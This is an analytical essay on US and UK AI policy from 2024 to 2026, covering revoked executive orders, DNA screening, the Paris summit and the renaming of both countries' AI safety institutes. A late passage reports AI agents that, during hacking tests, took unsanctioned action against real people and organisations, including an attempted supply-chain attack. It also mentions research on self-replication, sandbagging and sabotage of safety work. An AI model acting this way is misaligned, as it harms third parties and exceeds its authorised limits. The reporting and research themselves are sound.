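The Commerce Department had tried to write the reporting duty into regulation. In September 2024 its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The law firm Steptoe explains in *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters* that developers of advanced AI models and owners of large computing clusters would have had to report every quarter and answer the agency's follow-up questions. The bureau said it needed the information to check that models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried little risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or terrorists.

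Commerce's reporting regulation was still a proposal when Trump took office. If Commerce had finalized it, the new administration would have had to withdraw it separately. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the reporting duty, because a president cannot repeal a law by executive order. Trump could have required the reports again under the same statute at any time.

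More than sixteen months after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump chose a voluntary scheme. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A clause bars reading the scheme as authority for compulsory licensing or approval. Even so, Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw a sharp change of direction. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May because he did not want to hinder America's lead over China.

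Trump's new scheme is weaker than Biden's because companies can decline to take part. It is also narrower, because its tests cover only cyber capabilities and leave out biological weapons and self-replication. But it may be better in two ways. Officials can examine the model itself, while Biden's order gave them a company's account of its own tests. The threshold also depends on what a model can do, while Biden's interim threshold was an amount of computation, which is only a rough guide to danger.

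Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported in August that the details were settled, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not published them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued in response to the June order that the public should not have to accept powerful AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

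The revocation affected testing less than reporting. NIST had already published its framework for generative AI, and the general risk framework it accompanied predated Biden's order. The US AI Safety Institute did most of the government's work with companies on frontier models. Biden's order did not create or mention the institute, so revoking the order did not abolish it. Trump's second order did not address the institute either, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out at the time, and its staff had to wait for a decision about their future.

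Biden had also commissioned a national security memorandum on AI, which he issued in October 2024. It told defence and intelligence agencies to start pilot projects with frontier models, and it also set rules for managing the risks. The Council thought Trump might cut the regulatory parts but keep most of the memorandum, because it was meant to strengthen American leadership. The White House did not reply when FedScoop asked for its position on the memorandum.

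### DNA screening

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone trying to build a dangerous virus could do the same. To screen an order, the supplier compares it with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. The government issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. Biden's AI order made screening a condition of research funding, on the reasoning that AI could make misuse much easier.

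In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Anyone who took federal money for life-sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework.

The January revocation cancelled the instruction behind this framework but left the framework in place. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department web page, carried a notice that a new version was coming. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says the May order "countermanded" the requirements and left the next steps uncertain. In June 2026 Senator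 Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, complained in his office's *OSTP AI Letter* (2026) that more than 400 days had passed and nobody outside the administration could tell whether a new framework existed.

It arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and it is tougher than Biden's. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes:

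- Suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through screening software that NIST has verified. Under the old framework they largely vouched for themselves.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

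The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Like its predecessor, it covers only people who take federal research money, so a private company can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. Bipartisan bills in both chambers would extend screening to the whole market.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's political momentum to rare bipartisan agreement on national security, support from an industry that wants legally binding rules, and a number of biosecurity incidents. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want such rules because they compete with firms that save money by skipping screening. Trump ended up strengthening a measure against catastrophic risk that began in an order Republicans had denounced as left-wing, but the eighteen months of uncertainty were still a loss.

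### Civil rights guidance and the government's own AI

The civil rights section of Biden's order had mostly produced guidance and reports. Revoking the order on 20 January 2025 ended the president's instruction to federal agencies to look for illegal discrimination involving software and explain the law to the software's users. The revocation could not change statutes such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so an employer whose software illegally rejected Black applicants was still liable.

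Other revocations in the same week added to this loss. On 20 January Trump also revoked the racial equity order that Biden had cited in his AI order, and Biden's 2022 order on policing. The next day he revoked a 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors. The Labor Department's guidance on AI in hiring was about those contractors' duties. Unlike the DNA framework, the civil rights guidance could not be defended on national security grounds, and Trump had just told every agency head to eliminate DEI.

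The government's own use of AI is a more mixed case, because the administration had to rewrite the rules. Under Biden, the Office of Management and Budget had issued two memos, M-24-10 on how agencies use AI and M-24-18 on how they buy it. O'Brien and Parvini write that agencies had to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them. The Council on Foreign Relations considered M-24-10 one of the most important results of Biden's order. Trump gave the office 60 days to revise both memos.

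The office issued replacements on 3 April 2025. Agencies still had to test "high-impact" systems before using them, assess their likely effects, keep a human in charge where appropriate, and stop using any system that did not meet the minimum standards. The replacements dropped the old memo's separate duty to assess a system's effect on equity and to mitigate algorithmic discrimination. Agencies can still find bias during ordinary testing, but they no longer have a specific instruction to look for it.

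### The reasons given

Trump and his staff gave three reasons for ending Biden's AI policy. In the second order, Trump wrote that existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and added the phrase about ideological bias. The administration also said, in a statement that O'Brien and Parvini quote, that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies developing and using AI.

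If the administration's complaint about burdens referred to a specific provision, it was probably the reporting requirement, which belonged to the order's work on catastrophic risk. This was the main duty that fell directly on AI developers. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies Biden's order as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. The complaint about ideology refers just as clearly to the civil rights section.

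The innovation argument could apply to almost anything, and the revocation did not follow it very closely. According to its text in the Federal Register, Biden's order had also told officials to speed up visas for foreign AI researchers, and Trump cancelled that instruction along with the rest. FedScoop found that nobody could say what would happen to a pilot programme giving researchers access to computing power and data, even though the programme strongly supported innovation.

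Trump left two other Biden orders touching on AI in force that week, Wiley noted. One was on building data centres, and the other was on cybersecurity and included research on making AI systems secure. Both were only days old, but Trump revoked another order that Biden had signed on 16 January, the same day as the cybersecurity order, so their age does not explain why he kept them. Evidently the White House did not object to everything Biden had done on AI, or even to everything he had done on AI and security.

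The two orders don't establish which reason mattered most. The first order's opening paragraph covers 78 documents, including several on orders of succession at government departments, so its attack on DEI is poor evidence of why the president revoked any one of them. The second order is specifically about AI and gives more space to innovation than to ideology, but a president can list reasons that please different supporters without saying which would have been enough.

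Some supporters saw the revocation as a defeat for people worried about catastrophe. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrating the end of the order that "AI doomers & decels" had worked for ("decels" are people who want to slow AI down). In his post, he gave the need to innovate faster as the reason and did not mention race or DEI. He was not speaking for the White House, and other supporters may have had other reasons.

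Neither of Trump's January orders repeats Cruz's claim that fear of AI catastrophe was part of a left-wing project. When Trump described the revocation in his June 2026 order, he took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers and did not mention ideology. By then he was asking the same developers to let the government test their models, so he had good reason to present the revocation as cutting red tape.

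## The Paris declaration and the renaming of Britain's AI institute

The dispute reached Europe in February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. Over five days, France held an "AI Action Summit" in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute. The governments made these choices for different reasons, although people often describe the events as a single retreat from AI safety. Only the renaming clearly separated fairness work from work on catastrophic risk.

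### France widens the agenda

The Paris meeting was the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park and continued in Seoul in May 2024. France had settled on the word "Action" and a broader agenda before Trump won the November 2024 election, so it was not responding to his administration. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a decision to "go big". Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries. France brought together more than 1,000 from over 100 countries and announced more than €109 billion of investment in its AI sector. CSIS thinks the size of the meeting helped with the investment but made agreement much harder.

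The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and international cooperation. Nine countries also founded a platform for "public interest AI", and the signatories noted that a summit had discussed AI's energy use for the first time.

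The declaration has one short paragraph on safety, near the end. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep working on "information integrity" and transparency. The text doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. It doesn't mention bias, discrimination or fairness either, though many people think the Americans rejected it as woke. The Bletchley Declaration, which the Biden administration and a Conservative British government accepted, had covered both bias and catastrophic harm.

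The Paris declaration is a poor example of joining concerns about AI bias and catastrophic risk, because France had added so many other subjects, from energy to linguistic diversity, that both concerns nearly disappeared. This was a loss for people worried about catastrophe, since the summits were the main place where governments discussed the subject together. Republican hostility did not cause that loss.

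### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February (*Remarks*, 2025). He said his subject was "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and recalled that an earlier summit had been named for safety. He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay "free from ideological bias", and the administration would look after American workers.

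In a passage about power stations and chip factories, Vance said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", which became his most quoted line on the subject. A little later he took up Cruz's argument from the previous summer about regulatory capture. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company.

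Vance then said that governments, businesses and non-profits had used AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas", and he recalled image generators that drew George Washington as a Black man and American soldiers of the First World War as women. Companies had designed the products he cited, and he gave no example of a government doing anything similar. Still, a listener would have heard about self-interested safety rules and absurd pictures within the same minute, as parts of one problem.

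Vance did not go as far as Cruz, who had called the existential dangers "all theoretical". He offered no opinion on whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. He promised to work with allies to keep adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people", a concern about misuse, though by hostile states. Near the end he described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands but useful in the right ones. He added that choosing opportunity did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters."

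Taken literally, the vice president's remarks made catastrophic risk a low priority without denying it. In practice, that distinction may have mattered little. Officials notice what a vice president mocks in front of foreign leaders, and the administration had already left the US institute's staff out of its delegation.

### Two governments decline to sign

Vance did not discuss the declaration in his speech, and neither government explained its refusal at first, according to the Guardian report in the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Journalists therefore had to work out the American reasons. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took them from the speech, especially its attack on excessive regulation. The Times reported in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* that the Trump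 administration had opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the official reasoning concerned regulation, but that many people had thought the references to inclusion and digital divides guaranteed a refusal.

The wording makes the report in The Times easy to believe. On his first day back in office, Trump had told every agency head to eliminate "diversity, equity and inclusion", and the declaration refers to the "diversity of the AI ecosystem", to "gender equality" and, repeatedly, to inclusion. But "inclusive" AI in the declaration largely means helping poorer countries obtain the technology, and "diversity" refers to the people and firms that build it. Google would not have had to change any pictures to comply with this language.

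"Sustainable" raised a separate problem. Trump had also attacked "climate extremism" in the order that revoked Biden's AI policy, and the declaration welcomes an observatory on AI's energy impact. An administration could object to that, or to the passages on international governance, which support a new scientific panel and a global dialogue under the United Nations, without having any opinion on racial bias. So the reported objection to "inclusive and sustainable" is evidence that the vocabulary of fairness put Washington off the declaration, but weak evidence that it was decisive.

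Britain gave a fuller explanation for not signing. A government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said that it agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more attention to "harder questions around national security". On its face, Britain was complaining that France had done too little about serious dangers. A footnote limits the declaration to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits, so some of those harder questions were outside its scope.

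The British government does not seem to have objected to inclusion or sustainability. It joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI and backed a separate statement on cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI and data, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

Many people suspected that Britain was following the Americans. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson denied it, telling reporters that Downing Street was "not aware of the US reasons or position", which is hard to believe because Vance had just given a speech on the subject. The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington". UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. None of this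 proves that Britain refused in order to please Trump. The national security explanation fits what the government did three days later, but a government that wanted to please Trump might have done the same.

The United States and Britain were not rejecting work on catastrophic risk when they refused to sign, because the declaration said very little about it. On that subject, signing would have committed the two governments only to praise for the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, still thought the symbolism mattered, and said Britain was undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI.

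About 60 countries and organisations did sign, though the counts vary. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs. The list that the French presidency released with the text has 57 countries, including China and India, if Estonia, which appears twice, is counted once. It also has several non-governmental signatories, such as the AI company Hugging Face.

### Four accounts of one renaming

On 14 February Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government published a press release the same day. Ten days later Kyle sent a written statement to both Houses of Parliament and a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee.

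The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, seems to contradict itself. It announces that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which sounds like a change, but quotes Kyle saying that the institute's work "won't change" and, in the same sentence, that it has a "renewed focus". The institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, added that its focus "from the start has been on security".

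Kyle's own three accounts are Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the written statement, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, and the letter, Kyle (2025). They differ from the press release and from one another:

| Document | Bias | Continuity | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | The institute "will not focus" on it | The work "won't change" | Not mentioned |
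| Munich speech, 14 February | Staff are "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" | The new name matches what most people would expect | It "would be catastrophic" |
| Written statement, 24 February | The work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias | Staff have "always" had these priorities | Risks may come from "the models themselves" |
| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | The institute "will not focus" on it | The new name matches "public expectations" | The same warning as in the written statement |

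In his written statement, Kyle described the absence of bias work as a long-standing fact, but in his letter of the same date he promised that the institute would not focus on bias in the future. Both can be true if the institute had never done much work on bias. In that case the promise required no change in its work, and the government had little practical reason to announce it.

The record partly supports Kyle and Hogarth. In the AI Security Institute's list of publications, no title or summary from the year before the renaming mentions bias or discrimination. Its first technical results, published in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the strength of safeguards. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, also saw continuity but disliked it. In *UK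 AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, she complained that the government was "doubling down" on a narrow set of risks when it should have helped people put AI to use.

The official remit had been wider, however, and had included bias from the start. Meyer disputed Hogarth's claim on these grounds, and noted that the institute had also invited grant applications on such subjects, including the risk that AI might reinforce social biases when transport or emergency services used it. Titles are a rough guide to research, and some work on bias may have gone on under other names. Still, the renaming seems to have withdrawn a commitment to study bias more than it ended an existing programme.

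The choice of words was also political. "Bias or freedom of speech" joins two subjects that need not be closely related. A researcher who checks whether emergency software sends help more slowly to one neighbourhood than another is not judging anybody's opinions. "Deciding what counts as bias" makes the research sound like a ruling on acceptable views, as Cruz had described it the previous summer. Kyle, a Labour minister, did not use the word "woke", and he may have wanted to keep a scientific body out of an argument it could not win. But the phrasing repeated much of the American critics' description of fairness work, and Meyer saw the new mission as part of a strategy of aligning with Trump.

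The press release did not mention loss of control, which misled people. Meyer, who published on the evening before Kyle's speech, concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be concerned with AI "running amok". But Kyle said in Munich that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "must be avoided at all costs". He repeated the point to Parliament. These public statements make it unlikely that the government was trying to quietly abandon the more speculative half of catastrophic risk.

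### The replies

Birtwistle told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that he was worried because the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. He pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the Dutch case, tax officials used software that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign of benefit fraud, and thousands of families fell into debt after wrongful accusations. Birtwistle also argued that the public may turn against AI altogether if governments ignore harms like these, a practical point that a minister keen on growth might accept.

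Dudfield called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was especially concerned about the data companies use to train their models. He said that if the government stopped looking at that data, the largest internet platforms would make the decisions by themselves.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that Kate Crawford helped to found, objected instead to the British institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) argued that frontier models have security flaws of their own, so bringing them into defence and intelligence work could make a country less safe. These critics saw "security" as a problem in itself because it changed whom the British institute worked with.

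Birtwistle had asked where the work on bias would go. Meyer had put a similar question to the government, which had not answered by the time he published. Kyle explained in his letter and statement that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, and through its work on AI assurance, which covers methods for checking that a system does what its supplier promises. The competition began in 2023 and was worth well under £1 million. The AI Security Institute reports annual funding of £66 million.

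The arrangement ended in July 2026, when the government broke up Kyle's old department. *Machinery of Government changes* assigns the institute and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, and online safety and disinformation to the culture department. It does not say who is responsible for bias in AI systems. Somebody may well have inherited the subject, but the assurance Kyle gave Parliament depended on a department that no longer exists.

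### What the institute did next

Less than four weeks after the renaming, the institute published a plan to look for technical solutions to misuse and loss of control. It then released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself to other computers without help. It later studied "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It also works on "control", which means keeping a system in check even if the system's aims differ somewhat from its operators'.

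The renamed institute's first grant programme was worth £5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project. According to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, Hogarth included "human oversight over autonomous systems" among its aims.

A much larger programme, the Alignment Project, followed in July 2025. It pays outside researchers to study how to build AI that follows human intentions and stays under human control. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* presented it as a joint venture with Canada's institute, Amazon, Anthropic and others, with over £15 million in initial funding. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The programme had received more than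 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects.

In one of the 60, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build an AI system with as little capacity as possible for pursuing goals of its own. In another, economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI. Researchers at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. This is the kind of long-range research that Good's remark about a "docile" machine called for, and little if any of it concerns hackers or fraud. The institute spent more on the alignment camp's central problem after it changed its name to "security".

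When Kyle warned in 2025 that danger might come from the models themselves, he was quoting a forecast. The institute later also found evidence of the problem in its own tests. In 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability, AI agents took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an investigation into why one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took this kind of action more often than the company's earlier models.

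The institute also continued to study AI's effects on society, contrary to Meyer's report that it was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks". In April 2025 it announced 20 grants from the "systemic safety" programme it had opened before the renaming. It went on to study whether chatbots mislead voters, how AI changes people's political opinions (a paper in *Science* in December 2025), why models flatter their users, and how much AI speeds up office work. Its research areas include "human influence" and "societal resilience".

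Bias is the exception, since no title or summary on the institute's publication list mentions bias or discrimination from the renaming to the end of October 2026. None did in the year before the renaming either, so this does not show that the renaming stopped work on bias. But the institute published a study of chatbots and voters without any apparent trouble, and that subject touches on free speech at least as much as a study of hiring software does. This suggests that the difficulty was not with "societal effects" as a whole.

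The institute's funding took longer to grow. Kyle's department, DSIT, planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from then until 2030, a cut of about 9 percent before inflation. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, equal to half of the £240 million planned for those four years. The same package included £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for two cybersecurity schemes.

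By then the prime minister was Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction, according to *Burnham* (Self, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. On the same day, the institute published a letter from its two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). British work on catastrophic risk had survived its separation from fairness work. The separation may have helped to protect it, but the alarming test results of 2026 would probably have brought it money and attention whatever the institute was called.

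### The same separation abroad

When Kyle warned Parliament about "the models themselves", he cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that governments commissioned at Bletchley and Bengio leads. Its chapter on malfunctions has consecutive sections on unreliable systems, bias and loss of control, so the report classes both a discriminatory hiring program and a system that escapes its operators as malfunctions. Kyle used the section on loss of control to explain the purpose of an institute that would not concentrate on bias.

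The next edition, published in February 2026, narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. Its coverage of malfunctions kept the sections on unreliable systems and loss of control but dropped the one on bias. It still covered effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. Political pressure may explain the narrower scope, but another possible reason is that the United Nations was setting up the broader scientific panel that the Paris signatories had endorsed, and two reports on everything would have overlapped. The United States, which had supported the 2025 edition, declined to support this one, so if the change was meant to win over Washington, it did not work.

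By early 2026, the international network of AI safety institutes, which the Biden administration had helped launch in 2024, had also changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But Canada and Australia still have AI Safety Institutes, and in June 2026 Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on "advanced AI safety and security".

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States and Britain both endorsed the closing declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. Like the Paris text, it is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and much of it concerns access for poorer countries. Two of the headings India had used to organise the preparatory work changed in the declaration. "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion for Social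 Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment".

The two substitutions suggest that Washington's objections in Paris concerned wording at least as much as substance. This evidence is inconclusive, because the New Delhi text is also voluntary throughout, and the Americans may have had diplomatic reasons to be more accommodating to India than to France. The declaration leaves catastrophic risk largely to voluntary measures by industry. Britain's main contribution on the subject was the £27 million for alignment research. Ministers announced it separately on 20 February, as delegates were preparing to leave, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

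## How the US institute lost "safety" and kept model testing

The British government renamed its institute in a single announcement and then mostly let it carry on with its work, but in February 2025 the Trump administration threatened to dismiss most of the American institute's staff. In March the institute's parent agency, NIST, removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from an agreement with outside researchers. The administration began rebuilding the institute in June, when the Commerce secretary gave it a new name and a list of priorities. The list included hacking and biological and chemical weapons but left out discrimination, which the founding remit had covered.

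### Threatened dismissals

In February 2025, Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissals of probationary employees, recent hires whom an agency can dismiss more easily than established staff. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was new.

Axios reported the plan alongside Vice President Vance's "hand-wringing about safety" remark in Paris the week before. His attitude may have made officials less inclined to protect the institute, but it does not explain the cuts. The Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, was targeting probationary employees across the government, an approach that hits new offices hardest whatever they work on. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* put the planned losses at NIST at 497 people. They included 74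 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of two teams in a programme that subsidises the American chip industry and is unrelated to AI bias or extinction risk.

An administration that valued the institute could have exempted it from the cuts. Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce secretary, seemed likely to defend it. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the cuts did not fit his testimony to senators at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, when he praised NIST and particularly its AI work. Jason Corso, a University of Michigan computer scientist quoted in Biometric Update, compared the administration's policy to a Trojan horse, in which an appealing message about American leadership in AI hid "the dismantling of federal responsibility" for it.

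The institute survived, though its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left by March.

### The March 2025 agreement

NIST's contract with outside researchers is better evidence of what the administration objected to. NIST does part of its AI work through a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits, which it set up alongside the institute. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, the usual contract for sharing work with a federal laboratory.

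NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the notice inviting organisations to join, listed 17 kinds of expertise that members could contribute. "AI Safety" was fourth, "Responsible AI" sixth and "AI Fairness" thirteenth. Others included red-teaming, psychometrics and economic analysis. A company that wanted to test models for knowledge of weapons and a university that wanted to measure racial bias would have signed the same document.

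In early March 2025 NIST sent the members an amended version. The magazine Wired broke the story, and Biometric Update gives an account of the changes:

- Scientists who worked with the institute had to take three terms out of their objectives: "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness".
- The old agreement had strongly encouraged technical work on finding and correcting discriminatory behaviour in AI models, particularly over gender, race, age and economic inequality. NIST withdrew that encouragement.
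- NIST asked members to work on reducing "ideological bias" instead, a phrase from Trump's order of 23 January.

NIST's own documents support the main point of Biometric Update's article. The agency still publishes a list of the expertise it wants from members, and by October 2026 none of the three terms was on it. The article does wrongly credit Biden's order with creating the institute, which the order never mentioned.

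In March 2025 someone in the government removed both causes from a federal contract. It is less clear what that person thought "AI safety" meant. The official may have wanted to end research on loss of control, to stop chatbots from lecturing people, or just to remove the brand name of a Biden project. If the aim was to stop the lecturing, then the people who warned in 2022 that content filters would discredit work on extinction were right about the mechanism, though the harm they expected was a loss of public goodwill.

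NIST's removal of "AI fairness" is much easier to interpret. It also removed the specific request to look for discrimination, so it cut work as well as terminology. Biometric Update reports no matching change to work on weapons or cyberattacks.

The request about "ideological bias" also makes it hard to call the amendment a retreat from studying bias in general, because NIST had changed which kind of unfairness it wanted its partners to look for. Researchers would test for racial and ideological bias in much the same way. For racial bias, they might give a model hundreds of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. For ideological bias, they might ask hundreds of questions that differ only in the political party involved.

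The amendment covered the consortium but not the institute's own testers, who worked with Anthropic and OpenAI under separate agreements from 2024. That collaboration was the core of the institute's work on catastrophic risk. NIST said the agreements provided for joint research on evaluating models' capabilities and safety risks and reducing those risks, and that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

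The consortium went quiet until May 2026, when FedScoop described a new announcement as the first news of it in some time and said it had been unclear what the members were doing. NIST officials later said they expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, seventeen months after the amendment. The delay affected members who had joined to work on biological weapons as well as those who had joined to work on bias. The sources don't show whether it was caused by the dispute over wording or by staff losses and a long reorganisation.

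### Lutnick's new list

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay inside NIST. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that staff would go on writing guidelines and testing systems, but in support of the administration's light approach to regulation. A summary that NIST (2025) prepared for its advisory committee that month described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research.

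Lutnick wanted evaluations to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also asked for work on "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI systems. According to CIO Dive, he wanted the institute to look for vulnerabilities and threats in both American and foreign systems.

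Ten months before Lutnick called the risks on his list "demonstrable", Cruz had dismissed the existential dangers of AI as "all theoretical". Lutnick may have meant that a tester can demonstrate the ability in a laboratory, for example by showing that a model gives a novice useful help with a dangerous procedure. He can hardly have meant that the harm had already happened, because nobody had carried out a mass attack with a pathogen that an AI model helped to make. If testing is the standard, discrimination meets it more easily than anything on his list, as ProPublica's investigation of sentencing software had shown. The standard may help to explain why Lutnick did not name loss of control, which in June 2025 was still mostly a forecast, but it can't explain why he left out bias.

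In his most quoted lines, Lutnick said that for too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint fits the institute badly, since it could not regulate anyone and tested models by agreement with their developers. Lutnick went straight on to promise that commercial systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". He thus justified continuing much of his predecessors' work on the same grounds he had accused them of using as a pretext.

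He also gave the institute a job that fits poorly with testing. Its staff were to represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. A tester who finds that a model helps users make nerve agents has to tell the company, and perhaps other governments, while someone advocating for that company abroad has a reason to keep quiet. Aviation and nuclear power regulators have struggled to combine these roles, and the institute was much smaller than any of them.

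Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the announcement as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission" with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness "above all". MacKenzie seems closer to the truth about which tests the staff would run on a new model, but Carvao has the better account of whom the tests were for. In 2024, Kelly had described her institute's purpose as reducing the risks of models, while Lutnick described its successor mainly as a service to the companies that made them.

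### What the AI Action Plan deleted and kept

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Trump had asked for it in January, in the same order that set up the review of Biden's policies. The plan told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the full text.

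A year earlier, Cruz had mocked nearly the same three subjects, along with the annihilation of the human race. The White House now told NIST to delete the three subjects, but made a version of the risk of human annihilation a priority for the government's testers.

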